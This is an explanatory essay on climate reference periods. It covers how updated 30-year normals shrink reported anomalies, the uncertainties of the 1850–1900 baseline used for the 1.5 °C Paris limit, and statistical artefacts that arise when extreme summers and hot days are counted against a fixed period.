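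Defenders of updating reply that it does not change the temperature record. Writing in The Conversation, Colorado's state climatologist and assistant state climatologist give the example of Fort Collins, where the update raised the normal summer temperature from 69.6 to 70.4 °F. A summer that averages 70 °F used to be slightly warmer than normal and is now slightly cooler, but it is still warmer than the summers of around 100 of the 127 years on record there. Domensino, in *Why you'll be seeing more blue on some climate maps*, warned Australian readers of the same effect on global maps, where the update turned some areas from red (warmer than normal) to blue (cooler than normal) though their temperatures had not changed.

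An update that lowers the anomaly raises the normal by the same amount, so the warming removed from the anomalies appears in the normals. In the table above, the town's normal rises by 0.20 °C at each update, equal to ten years of warming. Anyone who sees both the normal and the anomaly can add them to recover the whole trend.

Real normals have risen in the same way. The Los Angeles Times reported that the new American annual normal was 1.0 °F higher than the one for 1971–2000 and 1.7 °F higher than the first, for 1901–1930. Finland's weather service opened its announcement, *New climate normal period 1991-2020 is taken into use* (2021), by reporting that the country's average temperature had risen by 0.6 °C since the 1981–2010 normals. After the 2011 American update, NOAA also published a map of planting zones, which had shifted northward and uphill.

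This is a good reply to the charge that updating conceals the warming, since each update reports it. It is weaker as an account of what people see between updates, because weather services announce new normals once a decade but report anomalies every day. Local normals can also move against the global trend. Fargo, North Dakota, got a slightly cooler annual normal in 2021, so its residents would have learned little about global warming from the announcement.

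NOAA explains in *Climate change and the 1991-2020 U.S. Climate Normals* that normals are for describing "what climate is like today, not how it's changing over time". It tracks the change by ranking each month and year against records back to 1895 and by publishing the long-term trend, which was 0.16 °F per decade for the contiguous states from 1895 to 2020. Updating the normals doesn't affect the rankings, because they don't depend on the reference period.

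That answer is enough for a gas company or a farmer, but not for the viewer in Terli's case, who hears one anomaly and has no reason to look up another product. WMO's advice to name the reference period doesn't help that viewer much either. People can't tell from "above the 1991–2020 average" how far the climate has warmed unless they already know how warm 1991–2020 was. Nina Kirchner and Alasdair Skelton, research directors at Stockholm University, used NASA's data to put that period 0.8 °C above 1850–1900. They expected the new normals to confuse some of the public about the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, which is measured from 1850–1900.

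### The figures people see

For global temperature, people do see figures other than the anomaly from the current normal. In November 2026, ABC News' *October was warmest on record globally as El Nino intensifies* (2026) reported that October was the third month in a row above the 1.5 °C threshold, and gave no anomaly from the current normal. China's state news agency, Xinhua, also led with a fixed baseline. Its *全球单月平均气温或首次较工业化前高出2摄氏度* (张 and 朱, 2026) reported that November 2026 was provisionally about 2.05 °C above the 1850–1900 average for the month, probably the first month on record to pass 2 °C.

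Agencies have published comparisons with fixed periods alongside those with updated normals. The 1991–2020 period came into use in January 2021. NOAA's *Global Climate Report* (2021) described that month as 0.80 °C above the twentieth-century average and the 433rd month in a row above it, a streak that began in January 1985. That streak couldn't exist against the 1991–2020 average, because the months of that period can't all be warmer than their own average. Copernicus switched to the new period the same month and also gave figures for the old one "for transparency", in a bulletin that the news site YubaNet republished.

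For local weather, by contrast, NOAA describes the normals as the basis for judging conditions in everything from the daily weather report to seasonal forecasts. WMO expects weather services to use the latest normal for monthly and seasonal maps, unless the maps are about climate change. Someone who watches only the local forecast could go for years without hearing a comparison with an earlier climate. The premise that updated normals hide the warming trend is much more plausible for that viewer than for a reader of global climate news, though it is unclear how many people get all their information this way.

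### How people read an anomaly

The remaining premise is that people take the anomaly for the amount of change. Anomalies are easy to misread. GeekRadar's *Earth was cooler on November 28 than on November 3* (2026) describes a case where the anomaly rose while the temperature fell. The global average dropped from 14.93 °C on 3 November to 14.38 °C on 28 November, but the 1991–2020 average for the date dropped further, from about 13.78 to 12.99 °C, so the anomaly grew from 1.15 to 1.39 °C. People don't think seasonal baselines hide the approach of winter, because they already know about winter from other sources, but they have no comparable experience of a change that takes thirty years.

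No experiment seems to have directly tested whether updated normals hide the warming trend. In a simple test, researchers could show two groups the same temperatures, compared with the 1991–2020 average for one group and the 1961–1990 average for the other, and ask each group how much the climate had warmed. The closest studies varied something other than the reference period.

One of them suggests that people don't simply copy the number in the forecast. In *Know Your Stripes?*, an experiment on charts that show each year's temperature as a coloured stripe, 315 participants estimated how much the world had warmed since 1850. Their average answer was 6.79 °C, about six times the IPCC's figure of 1.1 °C for 2011–2020. Only 17% gave an answer of 0, 1 or 2 °C, and the chart condition made no significant difference. If people had mistaken anomalies of a few tenths of a degree for the total warming,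 their estimates should have been too low. But the answers varied so widely that many were probably guesses, and a person can overestimate the warming and still think it harmless.

Slashdot's *'Boiling Frog' Effect Makes People Oblivious To Threat of Climate Crisis* describes another experiment, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether people notice warming more easily in binary data, such as whether a lake froze each winter, than in a temperature graph. Whether a lake freezes is a fixed standard of sorts, but the experiment compared two ways of displaying data, not two reference periods.

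The best evidence that reported comparisons affect opinion comes from record-breaking days. Hyde and Albarracín (2023), in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, matched American survey answers to local heat records. Each record-breaking day in a county in 2022 made residents more likely to think that excessive heat was getting worse, after allowing for average temperatures and the number of extremely hot days. Sixteen such days had about as large an effect as being an average Democrat rather than an independent. The effect was stronger among people more sceptical of climate science.

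People can't feel whether a hot day has broken a record, so they presumably learn it from the news. A record compares a day with every earlier day measured, so updating the normals doesn't change it. The result fits Mann's worry that the choice of comparison matters, but it is observational and doesn't show that replacing one thirty-year average with another has any effect.

There is also reason to doubt that official normals are the main cause of any complacency, because people's own sense of normal weather changes over time. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019) estimated this personal baseline from Twitter data and applied it to climate projections. Even with large temperature increases, the anomalies that people would notice stayed small and hard to distinguish from zero throughout the twenty-first century.

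If someone's idea of normal is the average of the last ten years, warming of 0.2 °C a decade produces an anomaly of only 0.11 °C, about a third of the anomaly from a thirty-year baseline. Even a rolling thirty-year normal covers a longer period than this. People would get used to the warming even if weather services had never updated their normals, so the updates can't be the only cause. But people need a fixed comparison from another source, because their own experience doesn't provide one.

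Mann is right that updating the normal shrinks the anomaly, but it is unproven that this hides the warming from the audience. The objection is strongest for local forecasts that give only the departure from the current normal. Even there, freezing the normals would be the wrong remedy, because everyone who plans by them would get forecasts that are too cold. Adding a second figure is a better remedy. Headwaters Wire's *October 2026 was warmest October globally, Copernicus says* (2026) gives the month as 0.90 °C above 1991–2020 and 1.75 °C above 1850–1900. The difference of 0.85 °C, nearly half of the total, is the warming that the current normal already includes. A forecaster in Fort Collins could do the same in one sentence by saying that a 70 °F summer was 0.4 °F cooler than the 1991–2020 normal but warmer than about 100 of the 127 summers on record.

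## The 1850–1900 baseline and the 1.5 °C limit

The 1.5 °C limit comes from the 2015 Paris Agreement, whose parties agreed to hold warming to "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. The agreement doesn't specify which years count as pre-industrial, or how many years temperatures must exceed the limit before it counts as broken. Climate scientists have settled on the 1850–1900 average as the baseline.

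Choosing a different fixed period wouldn't change the trend, but it would change when temperatures cross a limit. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (2025), Forster, Smith and colleagues estimated that human activity was warming the world by about 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate, temperatures would cross 1.5 °C nearly four years earlier if the baseline were 0.1 °C cooler.

### Why 1850–1900

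The reasons for using 1850–1900 are practical. In *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, Chen, Rojas and colleagues explain that permanent observing networks first produced near-global measurements in those years, and that climate models' historical simulations start in 1850. The IPCC describes the period as an approximation of pre-industrial conditions. "For sure, 1850 is not the start of industrialization," Colin Morice of the UK Met Office says in Mooney's CNN report, *New data raises questions about how much the Earth has warmed* (2025).

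*Estimating Changes in Global Temperature since the Preindustrial Period* (Hawkins, Ortega and colleagues, 2017) reports that the final draft of the IPCC's 2013 report called 1850–1900 "pre-industrial", and that governments had the word removed at the approval session. The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 °C used the period as a stand-in for pre-industrial temperatures, and the 2021 report kept it for continuity. WMO also uses 1850–1900 to track the Paris targets, although its reference normal for other long-term comparisons is 1961–1990.

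### Few and uneven measurements

Large parts of the world had no thermometers in 1850–1900. Even at the end of the century, there were too few stations to estimate temperatures in Antarctica, the interior of Africa or the Amazon, according to *An observational record of global gridded near-surface air temperature change over land* (Morice, Berry and colleagues, 2025). Ships had taken measurements in every ocean by the 1880s, but very few in the Southern Ocean and the far north.

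These gaps bias the estimate of warming if the unmeasured regions warmed at a different rate from the rest. Suppose 90% of the globe has warmed by 1.0 °C and the unmeasured 10%, mostly in the Arctic, has warmed by 2.5 °C. The true average is 1.15 °C, but an analyst who leaves out the unmeasured regions will get 1.0 °C. Filling the gaps from the nearest stations reduces this bias, but where stations are sparse, it can also spread one unusual reading over a large area.

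Hawkins and colleagues compared three datasets that reach back to 1850. Warming from 1850–1900 to 1986–2005 was 0.61 °C in the one that left gaps unfilled, and 0.65 and 0.71 °C in the two that filled them. All three used the same sea temperatures and similar land stations, so they would share any error in those measurements. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the 0.10 °C spread.

The instruments also changed. Before weather services adopted the Stevenson screen, a white box with slatted sides, many thermometers were in shelters that let in sunlight, and they read too high in summer. Morice and colleagues adjusted the records of 1,960 stations for this, which lowered estimates of global land temperatures in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by less than 0.1 °C.

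Scientists also disagree about which temperature to measure at sea. Most global datasets combine air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea, but studies of climate models usually use air temperatures everywhere. On the evidence available in 2017, Hawkins and colleagues thought that air temperatures had risen faster, and that anyone who wanted the change in air temperature should probably add 0.05 to 0.10 °C to their estimate of warming. Four years later, the IPCC concluded that the two measures differ by at most 10%, but it had low confidence about which has risen more. Morice and colleagues' new dataset, GloSAT, uses air temperatures over the oceans and shows slightly less warming, contrary to what the models predict. At 1.5 °C, a 10% difference is 0.15 °C, or more than five years of warming at the recent rate.

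### Warming before 1850

People had already changed the atmosphere by 1850. Carbon dioxide rose from about 278 to 285 parts per million between 1750 and 1850, about as much as it now rises in three years. Chen and colleagues attribute most of this increase to changes in land use, such as clearing forests, because fossil fuels had produced only about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the atmosphere had gained about 55 billion.

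The IPCC estimates that the world warmed by about 0.1 °C between around 1750 and 1850–1900, with a likely range (at least 66% probability) of −0.1 to +0.3 °C. It estimates that people caused 0.0 to 0.2 °C of warming over that time. It leaves this early warming out of its totals, partly for consistency with its previous reports and partly because the estimate is less certain than those for later periods.

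Hawkins and colleagues argued that 1720–1800 is the best period to call pre-industrial. Human influence was very weak then, and solar and volcanic activity were closer to modern levels than in the decades before or after. Before 1720 the sun was unusually quiet, and several large tropical eruptions had cooled the seventeenth century. After 1800 the sun went through another quiet spell, and there was a series of eruptions, including Tambora in 1815. But very few thermometer records go back to the eighteenth century.

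They therefore estimated the temperature of 1720–1800 in three indirect ways. In the first, they fitted observed temperatures since the nineteenth century to the estimated effects of greenhouse gases, other human influences, the sun and volcanoes, and used the fit to estimate temperatures back to 1765. This gave 0.64 to 0.76 °C of warming between 1765–1800 and 1986–2005, depending on the dataset. The second used simulations of the last thousand years by three climate models. These gave estimates from 0.51 to 1.04 °C, and Hawkins and colleagues gave them less weight because the range was so wide.

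The third method used a few long thermometer records. Since 1850, temperatures in central England, which covers 0.005% of the Earth's surface, have risen and fallen with the global average from decade to decade, but by about 1.2 times as much. If the same ratio held in the eighteenth century, dividing earlier English temperature changes by 1.2 gives a rough global estimate. This method gave 0.64 °C of warming since 1720–1800, or 0.75 °C since 1765–1800. The first figure is lower because the 1720s and 1730s were unusually warm in England.

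Hawkins and colleagues judged that the world had likely warmed by 0.55 to 0.80 °C between pre-industrial times and 1986–2005. The IPCC's figure, measured from 1850–1900, was 0.61 °C, near the bottom of that range. Hawkins and colleagues estimated that 1850–1900 was about 0.05 °C warmer than 1720–1800, but the difference was not statistically significant. Starting the English average in 1765 instead of 1720 changes the result by twice as much, so records like these are not enough to establish a difference that small. They concluded that 1850–1900 was a reasonable substitute for a pre-industrial baseline.

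GloSAT extends the global thermometer record back to the 1780s. Measurements of sea temperature are scarce before the 1850s, but ships of the British East India Company and other fleets had been recording air temperature for decades. Morice and colleagues corrected these readings because sunshine heated the ships during the day. Before 1820, almost all the land stations are in Europe, where temperatures can change very differently from the global average. At Hohenpeissenberg in the Bavarian Alps, where monks began taking readings in 1781, the last ten years were nearly 3 °C warmer than the average for 1781–1849.

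In GloSAT, the decades before 1850 are clearly cooler than 1850–1900, but much of the difference is due to volcanoes. Tambora and an eruption of unknown location in 1808 or 1809 cooled the early nineteenth century, and some of the later warming was a recovery from them. Thermometer records alone are not enough to separate that recovery from human influence.

Ballinger, Schurer and colleagues (2026), in *Importance of beginning industrial-era climate simulations in the eighteenth century*, ran a climate model twice to isolate the human contribution to warming between 1750 and 1850. One run held greenhouse gases, farmland and air pollution at their 1750 levels, and the other at their 1850 levels. The sun and volcanoes were the same in both. The runs lasted hundreds of years, long enough for random variations to average out. The run with 1850 levels was 0.09 °C warmer.

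The 0.09 °C is precise only for one model, UKESM1.1, which has a relatively high climate sensitivity. It warms a lot for a given increase in carbon dioxide, so the estimate may be too high. But people had been clearing land long before 1750, and the estimate leaves out any effect of that earlier clearing because both runs include it. Piers Forster of the University of Leeds, who used the relationship between temperature and carbon dioxide instead, told CNN that the extra warming was between 0.1 and 0.2 °C. These results support the IPCC's range of 0.0 to 0.2 °C without narrowing it much.

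The extra 0.09 °C of early human-caused warming is enough to matter for the limit, since adding it would raise WMO's figure for 2025 from 1.43 °C above 1850–1900 to 1.52 °C. Zeke Hausfather of Berkeley Earth warned in Mooney's report against drawing conclusions about the Paris goals from this, because people generally understand those goals as measured from 1850–1900. Peter Thorne of Maynooth University, who reviewed the GloSAT paper, partly agreed. He thinks the early warming means that people have changed the climate more than the usual figure implies, but that it doesn't bring the effects of climate change any closer. Scientists have almost always calculated those effects relative to a much more recent period, and an older baseline doesn't change how much warming since that period it would take to cause them.

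### How revisions change reported warming

Scientists still revise their estimates of how much the world has warmed since the fixed period 1850–1900. In December 2020 the Met Office published a new version of its global temperature record, HadCRUT5. ICCI, an organisation concerned with the world's snow and ice, reported in *Major Temperature Dataset Revises Estimates of Warming Upwards by 18%* that the update raised the estimate of warming since the industrial revolution from 0.91 to 1.07 °C. The increase of 0.16 °C, which came partly from better coverage of the Arctic, equals about six years of warming at the recent rate. *Why the new Met Office temperature record shows faster warming since 1970s* (Hausfather, 2020) reports that the record went from one of the slowest-warming to the fastest.

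The IPCC's estimate rose for the same kind of reason. Its 2013 report put the warming from 1850–1900 to 2003–2012 at 0.78 °C, and its 2021 report put the warming to 2011–2020 at 1.09 °C, with a 90% range of 0.95 to 1.20 °C. About 0.19 °C of the increase was new warming between the two decades. New data and methods added about 0.1 °C, which the IPCC notes "does not represent additional physical warming".

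A revision like this also changes what a limit of 1.5 °C means. In its 2018 special report, the IPCC estimated that the world had warmed by 0.87 °C between 1850–1900 and 2006–2015. Reaching 1.5 °C would therefore take another 0.63 °C of warming, and scientists could study how that much more would affect crops or coral reefs. The 2021 report raised the 0.87 °C estimate to 0.94 °C. The effects that scientists had expected at 1.5 °C are still expected after another 0.63 °C of warming, but that is now 0.94 + 0.63 = 1.57 °C above 1850–1900. The 1.5 °C limit has become slightly stricter, because it now allows 0.56 °C of warming after 2006–2015 instead of 0.63 °C.

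Hawkins and colleagues suggested that governments could restate the limit relative to a recent, well-measured period, for example as "well below X °C above 1986–2005". Later discoveries about the nineteenth century would then not affect whether the world was over the limit. Given Hawkins and colleagues' range for past warming, the equivalent of 1.5 °C could be between 0.70 and 0.95 °C above 1986–2005, a difference of about nine years of warming. Governments would have to negotiate a value for X, but only once. The new figure would also leave out the warming before 1986–2005, and people might take the smaller number to mean that less warming had happened.

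### Years above 1.5 °C

WMO put 2024 at 1.55 ± 0.13 °C above the 1850–1900 average, which made it the first calendar year above 1.5 °C on WMO's central estimate. In January 2026, WMO announced 1.44 ± 0.13 °C for 2025, based on eight datasets, and two months later it gave 1.43 ± 0.13 °C in its *State of the Global Climate 2025*. The average for 2023–2025 was 1.48 °C.

The margin of error is 0.13 °C, so 2024 may have been below 1.5 °C and 2025 may have been above it. The order of recent years is much more certain, because an error in the 1850–1900 average affects them all equally. The three warmest years on record are 2023, 2024 and 2025 in all eight datasets, and 2025 is third in six of them.

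Single months have gone much higher, up to the provisional 2.05 °C for November 2026 from the previous section. An El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures for about a year, was strengthening at the time.

Scientists interpret the Paris limit of 1.5 °C as applying to long-term warming, so a single month or year above 1.5 °C doesn't break it. The IPCC averages temperatures over twenty years to smooth out natural swings such as El Niño. It dates the crossing to the middle of the first twenty-year period whose average warming is above 1.5 °C.

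This definition delays confirmation by about ten years. Forster, Smith and colleagues estimated that human-caused warming had reached 1.36 °C in 2024. If it continues at 0.027 °C a year, it will pass 1.5 °C in 2029. At that rate, the first twenty-year period to average more than 1.5 °C will be 2020–2039, so the crossing can't be confirmed until the start of 2040, when warming will be about 1.77 °C. The lag comes from averaging the recent years, so a fixed baseline doesn't prevent it. A thirty-year normal lags behind a warming climate for the same reason.

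### Confirming the crossing sooner

As a remedy, Betts, Belcher and colleagues proposed in *Approaching 1.5 °C* (2023) to average the observed temperatures of the past ten years with forecasts for the next ten. This is still a twenty-year average, but it is centred on the present. For 2022 it gave 1.26 °C, with a range of 1.13 to 1.43 °C.

Half of the twenty-year average comes from forecasts, but errors in them have a limited effect. If forecasters expect 0.37 °C of warming a decade and the true rate is 0.27 °C, their forecasts will be 0.01 °C too high in the first year and 0.10 °C too high in the tenth, or 0.055 °C on average. Because the other ten years are observed, the twenty-year average will be too high by less than 0.03 °C, or about one year of warming. Waiting for the observations would delay the result by ten years. A large volcanic eruption could make the forecasts wrong by more,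 though its cooling would fade within a few years.

Scientists can also estimate human-caused warming directly. They use climate models to work out the pattern of temperature change that greenhouse gases and air pollution should have produced, then find the combination of human and natural effects that best matches the observations. These estimates don't need data from future years. Over a decade, they are close to the observed warming. For 2010–2019, the IPCC put human-caused warming at 1.07 °C and observed warming at 1.06 °C. The difference is larger in single years. For 2024, the estimate of human-caused warming was 1.36 °C, while the WMO put observed warming at 1.55 °C.

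Using human-caused warming would also settle whether the Paris Agreement's limits refer only to warming caused by people. Hawkins and colleagues assumed that they do, but noted that the text doesn't say so. But the result depends on the models as well as the thermometers. The range for 2024 was 1.1 to 1.7 °C, so even by this measure the world may already have passed 1.5 °C.

Two papers from 2025 address what the recent heat implies about the long-term average. In *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within the 20-year period that will reach the Paris Agreement limit*, Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler looked at lower warming levels that the world had already passed. The first year above each level had fallen within the first twenty-year period whose average reached that level, and they concluded that the same was probably true of 1.5 °C.

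A simple calculation shows why this is likely. Suppose that the trend rises by 0.027 °C a year and that individual years scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, each independent of the last:

| Years until the trend reaches 1.5 °C | Trend (°C) | Chance that this year is above 1.5 °C | Chance that at least one year so far has been above 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | under 1% | under 1% |
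| 8 | 1.28 | 2% | 3% |
| 6 | 1.34 | 5% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 14% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 29% | 61% |
| 0 | 1.50 | 50% | 88% |

The first year above 1.5 °C typically comes two or three years before the trend reaches that level, and almost never more than ten years before. In about 82% of cases, the trend reaches 1.5 °C between zero and six years after the first such year. If 2024 was the first, that range runs from 2024 to 2030. Extending the human-caused trend gives a date of 2029, which falls within it. The calculation simplifies the real climate, in which El Niño can make two warm years follow each other, and it assumes that 2024 really was above 1.5 °C.

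Cannon (2025), in *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach of Paris Agreement threshold*, used a stricter test, twelve consecutive months at or above 1.5 °C. June 2024 completed such a run. In climate model simulations, long-term warming had usually passed 1.5 °C before this happened. The two papers are compatible, because twelve consecutive months above 1.5 °C are rarer than a year that averages above it, and so tend to come later. But Cannon's result depends on the models simulating natural variability realistically. If real temperatures vary more than simulated ones, such a run could come earlier relative to the long-term crossing than in the simulations.

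Cannon's result suggests that long-term warming may already have passed 1.5 °C, while the estimate of human-caused warming puts the crossing a few years away. The latter seems the better guide because it uses the whole temperature record rather than one exceptional year. Neither can give an exact date. WMO's margin of 0.13 °C equals almost five years of warming in either direction, and waiting for the full twenty-year average would remove the natural swings but not the uncertainty about temperatures in 1850–1900.

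## Counting hot summers against a fixed period

The doubts about the 1850–1900 average come mostly from sparse measurements. Even where measurements are plentiful, a fixed baseline can mislead if researchers use it to count extremes rather than to track an average. One example is a dispute about hot summers that began with *Public Perception of Climate Change and the New Climate Dice* (Hansen, Sato and Ruedy, 2012). The paper examined whether ordinary people should be able to notice climate change despite variable weather.

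### The climate dice

For each small area, Hansen and colleagues calculated how far each summer's temperature was from the 1951–1980 average. They then divided this difference by the standard deviation (σ) of the area's summer temperatures in those years, which measures how much they usually vary. A summer 2 °C warmer than average scores +2σ where σ is 1 °C, and +4σ where σ is 0.5 °C. This puts every place on the same scale, so researchers can count extremes across the whole map. Sippel explains in *How to quantify changes in climate extremes without inducing artefacts?* that many studies do this because extremes are too rare to count at any one place.

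On a bell curve, a third of summers fall above +0.43σ, a third below −0.43σ and a third in between. Hansen and colleagues called these hot, cold and average, and represented them with a die that had two red, two blue and two white faces. In the decade before their study, about 75% of summers over land were hot, equivalent to between four and five red faces. About 10% were cold, down from a third.

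Extreme heat had increased far more. Only 0.13% of a bell curve lies above +3σ, so in a typical summer of 1951–1980 such heat should have covered 0.1–0.2% of the globe. In the years up to 2011 it covered about 10% of the land, roughly fifty times the expected share. In 1941, the worst year of the 1930s and 1940s by this measure, it covered only 2.7%. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the extreme summers around Moscow in 2010 and in Texas in 2011 almost certainly wouldn't have happened without global warming.

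"Perception of Climate Change" recommended a fixed, early reference period, 1951–1980. Global temperature was fairly stable in those years, and no earlier period had good station coverage worldwide. Temperatures were also within the range that wildlife and farming have adapted to during the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age.

They also objected that rolling baselines hide increases in variability as well as warming. The average standard deviation (σ) of local summer temperatures was 0.50 °C in 1951–1980 and 0.58 °C in 1981–2010, which suggested that summers had become more variable. A summer 1.5 °C above average is +3σ using the earlier figure but only +2.6σ using the later one. Critics questioned whether variability had increased at all.

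### Inside and outside the reference period

Counts of extremes can jump at the end of a reference period even if the climate never changes. Nobody knows a place's true average and σ, so researchers estimate both from the summers of the reference period. An unusually hot summer in that period raises both estimates, which lowers its own score, but one in a later year doesn't affect them.

Suppose a town has a ten-year reference period with four summers at 19 °C, two at 20 °C and four at 21 °C. The average is 20 °C and σ is 0.94 °C. If the eleventh summer reaches 24 °C, it scores +4.2σ. Now suppose the 24 °C summer had instead replaced one of the 20 °C summers in the reference period. The average would be 20.4 °C, σ would be 1.58 °C, and the hot summer would score only +2.3σ. No summer inside a ten-year reference period can reach +3σ, however hot it is, because the highest possible score among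 n years is (n − 1)/√n, or 2.85 for ten years.

With thirty years the limit is 5.3, so scores above +3σ are possible but still too rare. Sippel, Zscheischler and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying changes in climate variability and extremes*, measured the effect on artificial data. They generated 10,000 series of 60 random values from an unchanging bell curve and used the first thirty values of each as its reference period. The share of values above +2σ rose from 2.0% inside the period to 2.9% outside it, an apparent increase of 48%. Their formulas also give the figures for +3σ:

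| | Above +2σ | Above +3σ |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Inside the reference period | 2.0% | 0.05% |
| Outside the reference period | 2.9% | 0.31% |

The rarer the extreme, the larger the error. Outside the period, the method overstates +2σ events by 29% and +3σ events by 131%.

Errors in estimating the average and the standard deviation, σ, both add extremes outside the reference period. Subtracting an average estimated from the period's n years changes the variance of the anomalies from σ² to σ²(1 − 1/n) inside the period and σ²(1 + 1/n) outside it. The anomalies are then divided by an estimate of σ. At places where that estimate is too low, some ordinary summers count as extreme, and these outnumber the extreme summers missed at places where it is too high. Scores after the period follow a t-distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution, scaled up by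 √(1 + 1/n).

When the climate is stable, the correction is simple because the distribution is known. With a thirty-year reference period, researchers should raise the threshold for later summers from +2σ to +2.12σ, and from +3σ to +3.32σ. In a warming climate they also have to estimate the trend, and a small bias remains. The bias shrinks slowly as the reference period gets longer.

When Sippel and colleagues applied the correction to summer months over Northern Hemisphere land, the area of extreme heat still grew substantially, but more slowly and smoothly than in the uncorrected figures. The error was largest where warming was small compared with the usual variability. Sippel and colleagues don't dispute Hansen and colleagues' main finding, that hot extremes have become much more common. In an unchanged climate, the figure after 1980 would have been 0.31%, far below 10%.

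### Uneven warming and wider variability

The other criticism is about the explanation for the extra heat. In 2001–2011, 8.2% of summers over Northern Hemisphere land were cold by the 1951–1980 standard, and 9.6% were above +3σ. A bell curve centred on +1.34σ with a standard deviation of 1.27σ fits these figures closely. The standard deviation for 1951–1980 was 1σ, so the distribution had shifted towards heat and widened.

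Either wider variability at each place or uneven warming would explain this. Suppose that half of all places warm by 0.5σ and the other half by 2.1σ, and that summers at each place vary as much as before. The standard deviation of all the scores together still rises to 1.28σ. About 9.5% of summers are now above +3σ, compared with 4.5% if every place had warmed by the average of 1.3σ. The estimation errors described above would raise the measured figure from 9.5% to about 11%. If the real pattern is similar, correcting for these errors would lower Hansen and colleagues' figure from 10% to 8 or 9%.

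Rhines and Huybers (2013), in *Frequent summer temperature extremes reflect changes in the mean, not the variance*, tested this on the same data. With Hansen and colleagues' method, the variance in 1981–2010 was 1.88 times that of 1951–1980. They then removed the other possible causes one at a time:

| After correcting for | Variance compared with 1951–1980 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.88 |
| Each place's average in each period | 1.49 |
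| Each place's trend within each period | 1.24 |
| The 35% fall in the number of stations | 0.98 |

A regional average based on fewer stations varies more, for reasons unrelated to the climate. After correcting for this last effect, Rhines and Huybers found no sign that summers had become more variable. They agreed that the recent extremes would have been very unlikely without warming.

The last correction is the weakest because it depends on an assumed size for station errors. In their *Reply to Rhines and Huybers* (2013), Hansen, Sato and Ruedy repeated their count using only the 1,886 of 6,147 stations that had data in both periods. The area above +3σ in 2001–2011 fell only from 9.6% to 9.3%. The fitted bell curve implies that the area would have fallen below 8% if the loss of stations had added as much variance as Rhines and Huybers estimated.

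Without that correction, the variance is still 1.24 times the earlier figure. Dividing by estimated standard deviations would by itself produce a ratio of about 1.07, so the real increase in variance may be around 15%, or 7% in σ. In Hansen and colleagues' own figures, σ rose from 0.50 to 0.58 °C, and removing local trends eliminated half of that rise, leaving a similar increase of about 8%. Summers may have become slightly more variable, but most of the widening came from places warming at different rates and from warming within the later period.

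Hansen and colleagues replied that the distribution widens because they measure it from a fixed period, which they chose because ice sheets, farming and wildlife are adapted to the earlier climate. This is a good reason for counting extremes against 1951–1980, just as oysters need an alarm with a fixed threshold. But predictions still depend on whether the average has moved or the weather has become more variable, because more variable weather would also bring more unusually cold summers for any given average.

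Sippel and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2013 study by Huntingford and colleagues, which had reported that temperatures were starting to vary more from year to year in places where they had varied little. Using the same method, Sippel and colleagues found that standardised variability rose by 12.9% from 1963–1980 to 1981–1996. Correcting for the reference period reduced the increase to about 6%, which was not statistically significant.

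A shifting baseline avoids the jump, since every year lies outside its own reference period, but it brings back the problem Hansen and colleagues warned about. *The 2021 western North America heat wave among the most extreme events ever recorded globally* counts the regions with extreme heat each year. The number rises over time when measured against 1981–2010, but the trend disappears when each year is measured against the previous decade. That fits a change in the average with no change in the spread, but doesn't prove it, because dividing by each decade's own σ would also hide a gradual increase in variability.

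Hot days can also seem more clustered when only the average temperature has changed. *Modeling inter-exceedance times of extreme heat days* (2026) compares the gaps between very hot days in Europe in 1960–1992 and 1993–2024. Hot days became more clustered at most locations when the threshold was unadjusted. When the threshold rose with the trend, clustering did not change uniformly, and in winter it mostly decreased.

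Rainfall studies can go wrong in a related way when they divide by a reference average. If one region's rainfall doubles from 500 to 1,000 mm and another's halves from 1,000 to 500 mm, total rainfall stays the same, but the two ratios, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25, an apparent increase of 25%. Choosing the driest regions by their rainfall in the reference period adds to the error, because some were only unusually dry during those thirty years and will be wetter afterwards anyway. *Have precipitation extremes and annual totals been increasing in the world's dry regions over the last 60 years?* (2016) found that the two errors had inflated the estimated increase in total rainfall in dry regions by about 40%.

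### Days above the 90th percentile

Climatologists often avoid standard deviations by counting the days above the 90th percentile, the temperature that only one day in ten exceeds at that place and time of year. They usually calculate a threshold for each calendar day from that day and the two days on each side, which gives 150 values over thirty years.

These counts also jump at the edges of the reference period. Zhang, Hegerl and Zwiers (2004), in *On the estimation of exceedance over a threshold*, showed that the 150 values contain less information than 150 independent values would, because a hot day usually follows another hot day. The estimated threshold is therefore too low, and more than 10% of later days exceed it. The share stays close to 10% inside the period because the threshold was fitted to those same days. In data from 210 Canadian stations, this produced an artificial step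 at each end of 1961–1990.

Their remedy is to treat every year of the reference period as if it lay outside:

1. Leave out one year, such as 1975.
2. Repeat one of the other 29 years to make a full set of thirty.
3. Calculate the threshold from this set and count the days in 1975 that exceed it.
4. Do this 29 times, repeating a different year each time, and average the counts.
5. Go through the same steps for every other year in the period.

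No year's data now affect its own threshold, so the steps largely disappear. The procedure gives years inside the period about the same small error as years outside it, which is enough for measuring change, although the share still isn't exactly 10%. Leaving the steps in could also mislead scientists who compare observations with climate models. If they process both the same way, both will have the same artificial steps, and the match could look like evidence of climate change.

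Zhang and colleagues also recommended using 25 days around each date instead of five, for a steadier threshold. But a long window in spring or autumn mixes days from different parts of the season, which can cause another error. *Pitfalls in diagnosing temperature extremes* describes a spot in the Arabian Sea where, in one climate model, extreme days become over 30% more frequent by 2071–2100 even though each period has its own threshold. This spurious increase comes from a change in the seasonal cycle. Subtracting the average seasonal cycle before calculating the thresholds, as Zhang and colleagues did in one test, should reduce this error.

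Resampling doesn't settle which reference period to choose. Changing the period shifts every anomaly from an average by the same amount. But Dunn and Morice (2022), in *On the effect of reference periods on trends in percentile-based extreme temperature indices*, found that the gap between percentile counts from different reference periods grows over time, so the same temperatures produce different trends.

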